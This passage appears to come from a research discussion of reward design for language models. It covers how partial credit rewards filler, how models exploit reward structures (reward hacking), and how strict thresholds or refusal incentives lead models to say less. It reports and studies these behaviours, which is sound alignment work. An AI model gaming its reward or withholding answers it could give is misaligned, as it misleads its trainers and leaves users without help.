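The drawback of partial credit is that it makes filler worthwhile. Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, chose a yes-or-no reward for medical multiple-choice questions because they think models can exploit the smooth gradients of a continuous one. Their algorithm, like GRPO, never uses the reward's slope, so smoothness is probably not the problem. A yes-or-no reward isn't enough to prevent exploitation either, judging by the variant that rewarded any precision above 0.5.

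Strict thresholds can also lead a model to say less. *Only Say What You Know* uses a different kind of threshold. It labels a reasoning step as reliable if the evidence supports a large enough share of the step's claims, then trains the model to base its answer on the reliable steps. F1 was highest with a cut-off of 0.4 to 0.5. At 0.6, answers became more precise but left out too much useful information, and at 0.2 too many errors got through.

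A developer could counter this by adding a preference bonus to Binary RAR for answers that pass. Suppose a correct answer always wins the judge's comparison and a refusal never does. With a bonus of 0.1, attempting a question earns more reward on average than refusing only if the model is at least 91 percent likely to be right. With a bonus of 1, that threshold falls to 50 percent. The developer then has to decide how many more wrong answers to accept in exchange for a more helpful model, which is the same decision that choosing the weights in a sum requires.
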